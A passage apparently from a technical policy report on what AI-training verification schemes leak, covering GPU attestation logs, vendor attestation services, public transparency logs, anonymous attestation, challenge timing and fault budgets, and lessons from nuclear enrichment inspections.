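If a training program crashes and the developer restarts it without rebooting the virtual machines, the chips may not need to attest again, so the restart may not appear in the attestation logs. Designs that tie attestation to the job reveal more. In the reference design in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a workload must attest before a key service gives it the keys it needs, and the key service sends its attestation logs to the operator's security monitoring system. These logs leave out the data being processed, but they give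 another team a copy of the job's start times.

Chips can also be grouped by their wiring. If the optional field for switch links is filled in, chips that list the same switches should belong to the same server or rack. If the field is empty, the shared random value allows a similar grouping, because one request to Intel's service can cover up to eight chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that knowing which chips are connected during a training run can help verifiers check claims about how much computation it used. They also ask for protection against leaks of the chip owners' trade secrets.

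Version numbers show when and how cautiously a developer carries out maintenance. A developer that updates 64 chips, waits a week and then updates the rest probably tests new drivers on a small group first. Two clusters that stay on different versions for months may belong to separate teams. An attacker can also use version numbers to work out which known security flaws a machine still has.

Pre-release drivers are even easier to identify. NVIDIA gives their reference certificates a special revocation status, and since December 2024 its online service has accepted them only if the request includes an opt-in, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The resulting token contains a warning. A competitor who saw it could infer that the developer has early access to NVIDIA's software, perhaps because the developer is preparing to use new hardware.

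### What NVIDIA learns from being asked

The simplest way to check a report is to send it to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed pass or fail. According to the privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, the company collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each chip. NVIDIA promises to delete the data once it no longer needs it to run the service, maintain security or fix problems, but sets no deadline.

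NVIDIA can also trace the requests to a customer. It announced that its attestation services would require a key tied to a customer account from 15 August 2025, and that it would slow requests without one. Product terms that NVIDIA (2026) updated in September also allow it to collect names, email addresses, service metadata and usage data from its attestation software.

If a developer started a job on 16,384 chips and sent the reports in batches of eight, NVIDIA would receive 2,048 requests within a few minutes, from one account and probably from a small number of IP addresses. It would know the size of the job, its start time, its approximate location and the identity of every chip. NVIDIA may already know who bought the chips, but sales records don't show when the buyer uses them together.

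Two smaller services handle narrower requests. One supplies the reference hashes. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows that a request to it includes the chip's product name and exact driver version in the web address, along with the customer's account key. The other service reports whether a certificate has been revoked. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for that service shows that a request contains the certificate's serial number. If the certificate belongs to a chip, NVIDIA learns from the request that somebody is checking that chip at that moment.

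Using another company's service may add an observer rather than replace one. When a customer asks Intel to check a server's processor and its NVIDIA chips together, Intel normally forwards the chips' evidence to NVIDIA and combines NVIDIA's result with its own. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, the customer gets no token at all.

Ansari points out that cloud providers already record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing, so even without an attestation log they can follow the activity of a developer that rents their chips. Confidential computing does not hide everything from the provider. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that on NVIDIA's chips, it encrypted the contents of control messages between the server and the chip but not their sequence numbers. The duration of some memory transfers also varied with their size, which might let the provider infer something about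 the chip's activity.

### What public logs have already given away

The best evidence of what a public log can leak comes from the web. When a browser connects to a secure site, the site presents a certificate for its name. After attackers used a hacked certificate company to impersonate websites in 2011, engineers created Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which anyone can look for false certificates. The logs use Merkle trees, so nobody can remove an entry without being detected. Roberts and Levin's *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent* observes that everything in the certificates therefore also stays public forever.

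On 2 May 2024, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI To Launch Search Engine* (2024) reported that the name search.chatgpt.com had appeared in these logs. OpenAI had not yet announced a search product. Rumours at the time pointed to a launch on 9 May, but Fortune (2024) reported the launch of ChatGPT Search only in early November. The log had correctly revealed the product about six months early, but not when it would be ready.

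*SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, lists unreleased products among what people can find in them, along with usernames, email addresses and business relationships. A writer at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, found companies' private server names just by searching the logs for the word "internal".

People read these logs quickly. For *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018), researchers created 11 web addresses with random 12-character names and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. Outside computers first looked up each name between 73 seconds and just over three minutes after it appeared in the log. One machine then scanned 30 ports on the researchers' servers, probably to find a way in. The researchers also guessed other names from patterns in the logged ones and found about 18.8 million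 addresses, only 1.1 million of which were on an existing public list.

Sigstore, a similar system for software, logs who signed what. A developer creates a temporary key, and Sigstore certifies that the key belongs to an identity the developer controls, such as an online account. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues propose that publishers of open AI models sign them and record the signatures in Sigstore's public log. These records would reveal little about a model that is already public. If a developer used the same log for internal checkpoints, outsiders might see which of its accounts had signed a file and when.

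Some AI companies that offer private inference already publish their own attestation records. In private inference, a user's encrypted prompt goes to a protected machine, where only software that the user can check can read it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that public logs record the machines' attestations and changes to the code, so anyone can later find out what was running on a given day. The company teemoon, which makes an app for one such service, NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image that the service has used since July. There were dozens, or one a week or more, so the records also show when the service updates its software.

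NEAR AI's configuration files are public too. One is called "GLM-5.3-Flash-SGL-TP4-W4AFP8". A specialist could tell from this name which model the service runs and which program serves it, that each copy is probably split across four chips, and that each weight takes up only four bits. Miller uses such records to look for security holes and doesn't try to count machines. Someone could count them if a log kept every machine's own certificate.

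The same openness can help attackers. In August, teemoon noted in reviews of the public files that some of NEAR AI's control functions had no password. In November, an attacker reached one of these functions through a flaw in another program and ran malicious code. It is unclear whether the attacker had read the files. Volunteers, who could also read them, nearly found the problem first.

The SANS writer rejected one remedy, letting customers keep their certificates out of the Certificate Transparency log, because malicious customers would be the first to do so. An attestation log has the same problem, because a developer who could leave out sensitive chips could also leave out illegal ones.

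### Keeping the vendor out of the check

One way for a developer to avoid telling NVIDIA about every restart is to check reports on its own machines. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* describes this method as having "Zero network dependencies after setup", but also rates its network dependency as "medium". The "medium" rating seems more accurate, because NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local software still relies on online services for reference hashes and revocation. NVIDIA no longer receives the report, but it can still learn from those two services which chips are starting and which versions they run.

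Reference hashes are easy to store because thousands of chips use the same few versions. The developer can download each file once and use it for months. Revocation answers are harder to store because every chip has its own certificates and the answers expire. NVIDIA's documentation shows a sample answer for a different kind of certificate, which is valid for 24 hours. If answers about chips are valid for as long, a developer that stores them will ask about each certificate at most once a day. NVIDIA could then see which chips started on a given day, but not when they restarted later that day.

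Asking NVIDIA about every chip every day, whether or not it is in use, would also hide the starts. For 16,384 chips with two certificates each, this means 32,768 requests a day, or one every 2.6 seconds. NVIDIA would learn the size of the fleet but not its activity. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores reference hashes and revocation answers on the customer's premises. It might be suitable for this purpose, but it requires an agreement with NVIDIA, which ranks it as the most complex of its options to operate.

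Stored answers also weaken the check. If NVIDIA revokes a chip's certificate an hour after the developer stored the answer, the chip will keep passing for another 23 hours. NVIDIA's token has a field that records whether the revocation answer contains the random value sent with the question. A match proves that the answer is new. An answer stored in advance can't contain a value that the verifier chose later, so the verifier would have to stop requiring a match.

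A verifier that doubts stored answers could accept "stapled" ones, which are signed, dated answers that the developer gets from NVIDIA and attaches to the report. The verifier checks NVIDIA's signature and the date, and doesn't have to contact NVIDIA. NVIDIA therefore can't see which chips interest the verifier, though it still sees the developer's questions.

NVIDIA could remove the need to ask about individual certificates by publishing one signed list of every revoked certificate. Everybody would download the same file, so a download wouldn't point to any particular chip. If 1 percent of ten million certificates were revoked, the list would take up about 800 kilobytes, assuming 8-byte serial numbers like those in NVIDIA's sample request.

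NVIDIA's product terms still give it access to some of the developer's own records. Customers must keep records of their production use of confidential computing for at least three years after their subscription ends, and NVIDIA or an independent auditor may inspect them, usually no more than once a year. A cloud provider that stores NVIDIA's answers for its customers must also publish how often it stores them.

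### One report for a whole cluster

The verifier may not need a separate report from every chip. NVIDIA's token already contains a single true-or-false result for all the chips in a request, and it keeps the details of each chip in a separate part that the main token refers to by hash. A scheme could apply the same idea to a whole cluster. A gateway machine at the developer's site would check each chip, remove duplicates and sign a summary:

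```
Chips checked:                 16,384
Different identities:          16,384
Approved firmware and driver:  16,371
Failed:                        13
Period:                        1–7 December
Root of individual reports:    (32 bytes)
```

The verifier would learn the total and the number of failures, but not which chips restarted on Tuesday or how they are wired together. The Merkle root in the last line still lets the verifier ask to see a few of the individual reports in the evaluation environment. A single true or false would be much less useful at this scale, because at least one of thousands of chips will often fail.

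The verifier now has to trust the gateway, which can attest to its own software. But an attestation shows only which software is running, and that software may have flaws. In the attack on NEAR AI, the attacker exploited flaws in software inside the protected environment, so a valid attestation did not prevent the attack. A flaw in the gateway would be worse, because it could falsify the count for the entire cluster. The gateway's program should therefore be short, public and the same for all developers. Weekly summaries would also delay the discovery of a problem by up to a week.

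### Counting chips without identifying them

Chips can also sign reports anonymously. In a group signature scheme, every chip has its own secret key, but the verifier checks all signatures with one public key for the group. The verifier learns that some genuine chip signed the report, but not which one. In 2004, cryptographers proposed a method of this kind, Direct Anonymous Attestation, for the security chips in personal computers. Intel used a related method, EPID, for protected programs on its processors. It later replaced EPID with ordinary signatures and a certificate for each machine, partly so that data centres could run the checks themselves without contacting Intel each time. This change removed the signatures' anonymity.

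Completely anonymous reports would prevent a verifier from counting chips, which is one of the main purposes of verification. Suppose a treaty's register lists 10,000 chips at a developer's declared site, but the developer has secretly moved 2,000 of them elsewhere. The verifier asks for 10,000 reports. If each chip has its own certificate, the developer can produce reports from only 8,000 different chips, and the verifier notices the shortfall. If the signatures are anonymous, 2,000 of the remaining chips can sign twice, and the verifier receives 10,000 valid reports with no way to find the duplicates.

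Direct Anonymous Attestation has an option that resolves much of this conflict. The verifier announces a label for each count, such as "December 2026", and every chip adds a pseudonym to its signature:

p = Bᶠ

Here *B* is a number computed from the label, and *f* is the chip's secret. The calculation uses a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover *f* from *p*. The chip also proves that it used its real secret. If it signs twice under the same label, it produces the same pseudonym, so the developer in the example could show only 8,000 different ones. Under the label "January 2027", *B* changes and so do all the pseudonyms. The verifier can count the chips again but can't match the new pseudonyms with December's.

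This works only if the labels change on schedule. A verifier that used the same label for every report could track a chip as easily as it could with a certificate, so the developer's machines should refuse any label that isn't on an agreed list. The pseudonyms don't hide when and where the reports are made. If 4,096 chips sign within six minutes, an observer can still see a cluster starting up, although spreading the reports over the month would help.

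Anonymous chips are also harder to revoke, because the verifier can't look up their serial numbers. With EPID, a chip could instead prove that it hadn't made any of the signatures on a list of suspicious ones, but this took longer as the list grew. NVIDIA would also have to add group keys to its chips, which currently rely on individual certificates. A firmware update might be enough for existing chips, but the verifier would have to trust NVIDIA to issue exactly one group key per chip, because a chip with two keys would be counted twice.

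Someone who can run a program on a chip can recognize it even if its signatures are perfectly anonymous. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long different parts of a chip take to reach different regions of its memory. It uses the resulting pattern to check that a customer has the same physical chip as before, without special access or any key from the manufacturer. A verifier might be able to do this if its monitoring software runs on the chips, but not if it only receives signatures.

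Anonymity also makes missing chips harder to trace. If only 8,000 of 10,000 chips respond, the verifier knows that 2,000 are missing, but not which ones. Without their serial numbers, it can't trace their sales history or recognise them if they turn up in another country. Export controls and some of the chip registers that Ansari discusses would require that kind of tracking. A treaty could let the chips sign anonymously as long as the monthly count is right, and require the developer to show individual certificates when it isn't.

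## What verification requests and replies reveal

Verification requests and replies may reveal information about training even if the developer's commitments don't. An observer who sees only when each challenge and reply was sent may learn when a training run started or when a new model is nearly ready.

### When checks take place

A verifier can check a developer in response to an event such as the start of a run, on dates fixed in advance, or at random times unrelated to the developer's work.

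Some of the rules that Cankaya thinks rival states might agree on would naturally lead to checks triggered by events. One would require developers to report their AI systems during and after training. Another would require a model to be on an approved list before anyone uses it, even inside the company, and the model might have to pass a set of tests to be listed.

The table shows the checks on an invented developer that starts runs on 12 January, 3 March and 20 March and plans to release a model in mid-May.

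| Schedule | Dates of requests | What an observer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by events | 12 January, 3 March, 20 March, 25 April | Three new runs, and a model close to release |
| Fixed | The first of each month | The timetable |
| Random | 9 January, 14 January, 22 February, 17 April | Nothing about the runs |

Encryption would not hide the dates in the first row. It probably wouldn't hide the purpose of the April request either, because a set of tests takes longer than a check on a new run. If the developer's last two models came out 19 and 23 days after their tests, a competitor could expect the next one between 14 and 18 May. A test with no release after it could mean that the model failed or that the developer was keeping it for its own use.

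Fixed request dates hide all this, but they give a cheater time to prepare. That matters less for hashes than for physical inspections, because the verifier can challenge old commitments. If a developer follows the rules only on the request dates, the verifier can still check the other days, as long as the developer has to keep the data. The choice of records still has to be unpredictable. Random timing is more important for checks on the present state of the hardware, such as which chips are in the building or what is in their memory.

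A random schedule can also reveal how many runs a developer has if the verifier applies it to each run separately. At an average of two checks per run each month, a developer with two runs would get about four requests a month and one with five runs would get about ten. The total rate of requests should therefore be the same however many runs there are.

A verifier can't schedule pre-release tests at random, but it could hold one session every week and use it for a routine check when no model needs testing. The developer might have to wait up to a week for approval. The verifier would still know about the model, but outsiders would see the same weekly session all year, provided the routine checks took as long as the tests.

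### How many challenges are enough

If a share *p* of the records is false, and the verifier picks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges, which would have a 96 percent chance of detecting misreporting if it affected 0.1 percent of records. That probability doesn't depend on the total number of records, so the verifier could send about nine challenges a day all year, whether the developer was training one model or ten. If the verifier instead challenged 1 percent of all records, a log of 200,000 entries would get 2,000 challenges and one of two million would get 20,000, so anyone who counted the requests would know the length of the log.

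Cankaya's overview gives an example of how small a sample can be. In the example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, and the computation needed for each zero-knowledge proof is based on a published figure for a 13-billion-weight model. If 100 more chips made proofs, the verifier could check about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules.

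The formula assumes that a check always detects a false entry. If checks miss half of them, 3,200 challenges have only an 80 percent chance of finding at least one when 0.1 percent of entries are false. The formula also uses the share of false entries, not their number, and the same share means more cheating in a longer log. In a log of 200,000 entries, 0.1 percent is 200 entries, while in one of 75.6 million it is 75,600. If only 200 entries in the longer log were false, the verifier would need about 1.2 million challenges for a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. A rule that limits the absolute amount of hidden training must therefore require more challenges for longer logs.

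### What a reply discloses

A developer's reply time can show where it keeps its data. Disks that read ten gigabytes a second would deliver an 810-gigabyte checkpoint in 81 seconds, while an archive that reads 400 megabytes a second would take about 34 minutes. If the developer didn't keep the weights from the requested step, it has to load an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training from there.

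Recomputing steps produces a pattern in reply times that reading them from an archive doesn't. Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, each step takes 20 seconds, and the verifier challenges single steps. Ignoring the time to load the checkpoint, the developer needs 20 seconds to recompute step 41,201 and 33 minutes to recompute step 41,299, but it only has to read a file for step 41,300. After a few dozen replies, the verifier could work out that the developer saves every 100 steps. It could also estimate the step time if the developer used the original cluster. On an eighth of the chips, the longest delay would be about four and a half hours, so an unusually slow month might mean that the developer had few chips to spare.

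In AFTUNE, the fine-tuning system from Jin and colleagues, the customer already knows which blocks the provider has to recompute, so it would learn little from delays about how the provider stores the record. If a scheme let the developer keep its storage plan private, the same delays would reveal that plan.

The amount of data behind each hash also affects the delay. Cankaya and colleagues consider the extreme case of one hash for a month of network traffic. The verifier would store almost nothing, but checking the hash would mean recomputing a month of work.

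For most challenges, a fixed reply time hides how long the answer took to produce. If every answer arrives exactly 24 hours after the challenge, the verifier can't tell whether a file was already on disk or took half a day to recompute. The deadline has to allow for the slowest honest reply, so it also gives a cheater more time to invent an answer, but a binding commitment should make an invented answer useless.

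Memory challenges can't work this way, because the speed of the reply is the evidence that the machine holds the data. Cankaya gives access times of about 0.1 microseconds for a computer's main memory, one to two microseconds for memory in another server, and several microseconds for a fast disk. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a device on the network could distinguish one server's memory from another's. If a device could, the exact times would help the verifier map where the developer keeps its data. The device could avoid this by reporting only whether the reply came in time.

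An observer could measure the length of each reply if replies travel over a connection the observer can watch. Giving every data centre its own evaluation environment, as Cankaya prefers, would avoid this. But each environment is another place that could leak, and the overview also considers sending the data to a smaller number of shared environments. In the example from Cankaya and colleagues in which one hash covers 150 frames, the developer has to supply every prompt whose answer falls within those frames. One long answer needs one prompt, while 15 short answers need 15. Longer replies could therefore mean that customers were asking many questions, although a single long prompt would look the same.

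Sometimes the developer can't find the requested data, perhaps because a disk broke, and this counts as a failed challenge. If a developer accidentally loses 0.1 percent of its files, 3,200 challenges will hit about three of them, and the chance of hitting none is only 4 percent. The verifier thus learns how reliable the developer's storage is. If the missing files all come from one week, the verifier may also learn when a storage system failed, although the gap could equally look like data the developer wanted to hide.

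Requests about storage can be more revealing than the data. A developer that asks to delete the records of a run after three weeks has probably abandoned it, and the amount of space it wants to free indicates how large the run was. A developer that asks to keep records for longer may plan to resume training from an old checkpoint. Likewise, if the verifier asks the developer to keep the records from 3 to 9 March for another year, the developer can guess which week looks suspicious. Keeping every record for the same period would make most of these requests unnecessary.

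### Faults on purpose

The evaluation environment releases a result only if both sides' computers agree. Cankaya points out that the verifier could smuggle out information by deliberately making its own computer fail.

The verifier might, for example, program the computer to give a wrong answer if the model has more than 100 layers. No result would then leave the facility, and the verifier would learn the model's depth exceeds 100 layers from the missing result. Cankaya counts this as one bit of information per fault and wants both sides to agree in advance how many faults are acceptable before they raise suspicion, but the draft does not specify a number.

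One bit per fault is too low if the verifier can choose which check fails. With 3,200 checks and at most one fault, there are 3,201 possible outcomes, including no fault at all. The choice between them can carry log₂ 3,201, or 11.6 bits. In general, *n* checks with up to *f* faults can carry

bits = log₂ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, f)]

where *C*(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* checks from *n*. Three faults could carry 32 bits. With 33 faults, or about 1 percent of the checks, the verifier could extract a 256-bit encryption key if its computer had access to one.

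Cankaya and colleagues similarly count the bits a developer could send out of a data centre by faking failures. The developer can send about 13 bits per failure by choosing where to break off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens. At Llama 3's failure rate, 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day, enough to send roughly a kilobit.

Neither method could carry a model's weights in any useful time. But Cankaya warns that even a few bits from the evaluation environment could matter, because the verifier's machines there handle weights, training data and customers' data. The budget should therefore limit the number of bits. Releasing a single result for each week's checks could reduce that number. With 52 results a year, three faults could carry about 14 bits instead of 32.

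A generous allowance for faults also helps a dishonest developer, who can fake a fault to block a bad result. Suppose 0.1 percent of the records are false, and the agreement forgives three faults among 3,200 checks. The developer can fake faults on the first three false records that the verifier challenges, so the verifier has to challenge at least four to catch one. The chance of challenging at least four is 40 percent, compared with 96 percent for at least one. If the agreement still forgave only three faults, the verifier would need about 8,000 challenges to get back to 96 percent.

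Repeating each failed check until both computers agree would avoid this, but every repeat gives the verifier's computer another chance to send a signal. Cankaya lists as an open question how much leakage from failures and retries is acceptable. A reasonable compromise might be to allow one retry on different machines and then investigate.

### Counting real activity through opened dummies

A developer can hide how active it is by mixing dummy commitments, which cover only filler data, with the real ones. An observer who counts entries then sees a steady total. But the verifier opens some of the entries, and if it learns which of those are dummies, it can estimate how many the whole log contains.

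Suppose the developer adds an entry every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the verifier opens 3,200 at random over a long period. If 1,600 turn out to be real, the best estimate is that half the log is real. For a real share *s* and *k* openings, the 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / k)

This margin of error is largest when *s* is one half. With 3,200 openings, it is 1.96 × 0.5 / √3,200, or 1.7 percentage points. The developer made between about 4,170 and 4,470 real entries a day on average. If each real entry represents one training step in a single uninterrupted run, the steps took between 19.3 and 20.7 seconds on average, so the dummy entries hid almost nothing from the verifier.

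The margin of error and the chance of finding a false record both depend on the number of openings, not on the length of the log. Even 100 openings would give the real share to within 10 percentage points. The verifier can also estimate the share for shorter periods. Spread over a year, 3,200 openings are about 62 a week, which gives each week's share to within 12 points. With that margin, the verifier could notice if training stopped for a week, but not if it stopped for an hour.

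A verifier that could choose its own entries might open all 3,200 from one interesting day. To prevent this, the two sides could choose them with a coin-flip protocol, like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose to generate random numbers for their network device. Each side commits to a random value, then both reveal their values and combine them. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to commit before seeing the other's value.

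This protects individual days, but not the average. The developer can hide the average too only if the verifier doesn't learn which entries are real. The evaluation environment can check a real entry by repeating the training step and a dummy by confirming that it contains only approved filler, and answer "valid" if the entry passes either check. It has to check the dummies because the developer could otherwise label forbidden training as filler. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that an entry is either a correct training step or a proper dummy, without revealing which.

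The answers must also all take the same time to arrive. Checking filler may take a fraction of a second and repeating a training step many minutes, so an environment that answered as soon as it finished would reveal which entries were real. Failed checks would still give a weaker clue to how many entries are real. If 1 percent of real checks fail because of rounding and checks on filler never do, the verifier would see about 16 failures in 3,200 checks when half the entries are real, and 32 when all of them are. Chance alone would shift these numbers by four to six, so the verifier could tell a log that is half filler from one with none, but could not estimate the share of real entries precisely.

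Checking some rules requires a total. In the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, a developer keeps a register of what its chips did and uses it to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. If the verifier is not allowed to count the real entries, the total has to be computed inside the environment or the proof, and the verifier learns only whether it is within the limit.

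### What enrichment plants kept secret

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar conflict for decades. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also produce material for weapons, so inspectors need to see inside, but its owners want to keep their centrifuge technology secret. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes how the countries with this technology agreed on an inspection method with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, its European counterpart, between 1980 and 1983.

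Under this method, called limited-frequency unannounced access, operators must let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours, either during an announced visit or without warning. That is probably enough time to cover equipment but not to rebuild pipework. For plants up to a certain size, the agreement expected 4 to 12 such visits a year. An IAEA guide for plant designers explains how operators can protect their secrets during a visit. Inspectors may follow set routes that let them see the pipes they need to check, with barriers in front of the rest. The operator may cover equipment with curtains only if keeping inspectors out of the area wouldn't be enough.

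Outside the halls, inspectors check the steel cylinders that carry uranium in and out. Boyer and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory wanted to replace the monthly scheduled inspections with mailbox declarations and short-notice random inspections. In their scheme, the operator enters its data every day into a secure computer, the mailbox, and can't take an entry back. It also keeps each cylinder on site for an agreed time. When inspectors arrive, they compare the cylinders with that day's entries.

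The mailbox serves as a commitment, the random date serves as a random challenge, and the mathematics is the same. In one example, the operator needs 19 days to produce 75 kilograms of undeclared uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. Boyer and colleagues assume that it won't do this during the two-week annual inspection, because it knows the date, so the 19 days fall within the other 351 days of the year. The chance that at least one of *r* random inspections falls on one of the 19 days is 1 − (1 − 19/351)ʳ. The inspectors need 13 visits to reach a 50 percent chance.

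Boyer and colleagues also calculated how long operators would have to hold cylinders, given different numbers of visits. The table's first two columns are theirs. The third is a new calculation of the chance that at least one visit falls within the holding time. The last column applies the same holding times to a developer that stores 810 gigabytes of weights after every 20-second training step, or 3.5 petabytes a day.

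| Random inspections a year | Holding time | Chance of a visit in that time | Weights in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 42% | 112 petabytes |
| 10 | 20 days | 43% | 70 petabytes |
| 14 | 14 days | 42% | 49 petabytes |
| 18 | 11 days | 42% | 38 petabytes |

The chance barely changes, because more frequent visits make up for the shorter holding time. Boyer and colleagues thought 10 to 14 visits would suit both sides. For AI, the difference in cost is modest. At the hard drive price Cankaya and colleagues assume, storing the data for the longest holding time would cost about €2 million, and for the shortest about €700,000. Remote challenges cost much less than sending inspectors, so a verifier could probably issue them daily and let the developer delete its data sooner.

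AI developers may want to hide their training schedules from the verifier, whereas operators of enrichment plants kept their technology secret but told inspectors how much they produced and when. In the version of the mailbox system that Boyer and colleagues proposed, the operator would report each cylinder's number, weight and enrichment level, and when it was connected and disconnected. The IAEA guide lists a detailed operating programme, supplied in advance, among the features that make a plant easier to inspect. The agency aims to verify at least 20 percent of the material flowing through, so the amount of checking grows with production. A developer that wants to hide its schedule can copy the random inspections and the fixed holding time, but it would have to put hashes in the mailbox instead of readable entries.

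The nuclear rules also put verification ahead of secrecy when the two conflict. Under the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, a state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets. The IAEA's safeguards glossary quotes the condition that these arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing what is needed to provide credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the site.

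## Deciding what may be revealed and testing whether more is

The enrichment agreements specified in advance what inspectors would see and what operators could cover. AI developers and verifiers have no equivalent agreement, and proposals range from a public record of every training step to only a pass-or-fail result.

### Layers, scale and what else

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that their public record is acceptable because it reveals only the number of layers and the approximate scale, which regulators already receive.

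This claim is most convincing for the model's design, which the scheme is designed above all to protect. A competitor can't learn how a model's layers work from restart times. In the formal version, the device on the network also mixes a secret key into its traffic fingerprints, so a verifier who can predict the traffic can't confirm a guess by hashing it.

It is wrong as a claim about the training run. An appendix to the same paper lists what its secrecy analysis treats as public: the planned length and schedule of the run, every root and traffic fingerprint, the sizes of the proofs, the positions the verifier sampled and the result of each check. According to the analysis, the proofs reveal nothing beyond this list, but the analysis doesn't cover what an observer could work out from the list itself. The list also omits the timing of entries, which reveals the run's schedule, its restarts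 and roughly the size of the cluster. "Approximate scale" also understates what is revealed, because an observer may be able to closely estimate the number of weights from the public running total.

It is more useful for a designer to ask which check needs each public item. The last column of this table is a new suggestion, not part of the paper.

| Public item | Use in verification | What would probably be enough |
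|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Comparison with network traffic, to catch extra training | Telling only the verifier |
| Running total of computation | Enforcing the declared limit | A proof that the total is below the limit |
| Time of each link | Showing that the developer committed before the challenge | One time for a whole batch of links |
| Positions the verifier sampled | Showing that the choice was random | Telling only the developer and the verifier |

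None of these checks requires competitors to see a link every 20 seconds. The proofs already show that the running total is below the limit, so the total could stay hidden.

The secrecy analysis covers proofs that an observer sees one after another in a single audit session. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make no claim about proofs from several sessions at once, which leaves another gap for developers with several projects.

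### The case for publishing more

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies reveal more than they do now by regularly publishing how they divide their computing power among different kinds of work. Outsiders could then see whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing less research. In their example, an agreed slowdown would cut the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable from about two-thirds to 20 percent, and serving customers would take 51 percent.

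To produce these figures, the company would log every workload with its chip-hours, chip type, time window and owner. For research jobs, it would also log the code, the datasets and any other jobs they started. It would sort the workloads into categories, estimate idle time and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check each disclosure, which would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that don't improve capabilities.

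A competitor would learn far more from the database than from the published shares. The database would show a ten-minute stop directly, but such a stop is only 0.05 percent of a fortnight, so rounding would hide it in the published shares. Dean and Larsen's proposal would therefore reveal much less to the public than a hash for every step, although it would make public a fact that companies usually keep private.

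Anthropic has already published a snapshot of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures meant for the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research compute in the week of 13–20 July, and AI-led research used about 12 percent. Anthropic released these figures about two months later, on 17 September. They are shares of an unstated total, so they don't reveal how many chips the company used.

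The company gave two reasons relevant to verification, quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). It wanted to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what the public knows, and it called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

Cotra (2026) argues more broadly for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. This is a strong reason to publish evidence about how models behave, but a much weaker reason to publish details such as the minute a cluster restarted.

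### The case for saying less

The opposite view is based on how hard it is to predict what people will infer from what is revealed. Certificate Transparency's engineers, for example, probably didn't expect its logs to reveal a search product six months before its launch. sjadler was hesitant about publishing hashes of AI agents' work partly for this reason, and the design of *FlashProve-Next*, which hides request counts from customers, is consistent with the same concern.

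A developer can't withdraw an entry from a public ledger, even if a later disclosure makes that entry more revealing. Suppose a developer publishes its total computation on the ledger today and its number of training tokens in a research paper next year. Readers could then work out the size of a conventional model from the two numbers together, though neither is enough by itself.

But this view sets no limit on how much to withhold, since an empty log would be the safest. Following it would also make it harder for the public to notice a lenient verifier. A workable compromise is to publish an item only if a check or a stated public purpose requires it. This rule would allow publishing Dean and Larsen's shares, because they help people judge whether a company is slowing down, but not the exact time of each hash.

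### What Anthropic kept back from the public

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment gives some evidence of what a developer considers sensitive. According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave it internal data on pretraining (the first stage of training) and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts, and interviews with staff.

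The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

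METR's agreement with Anthropic also let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed, much as the number and timing of hashes can reveal facts that the hashes conceal.

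This is only indirect evidence about training logs. The assessment was about the speed of research, and outsiders can't tell whether the redacted parts included cluster sizes or schedules. Meta and ByteDance have published facts of this kind, including failure counts, but in papers about past work. A number may be valuable to a competitor during a run and harmless by the time it appears in a paper. A rule that classifies restart counts as secret or public without specifying a date wouldn't account for this change.

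### A verifier is not the same as a competitor

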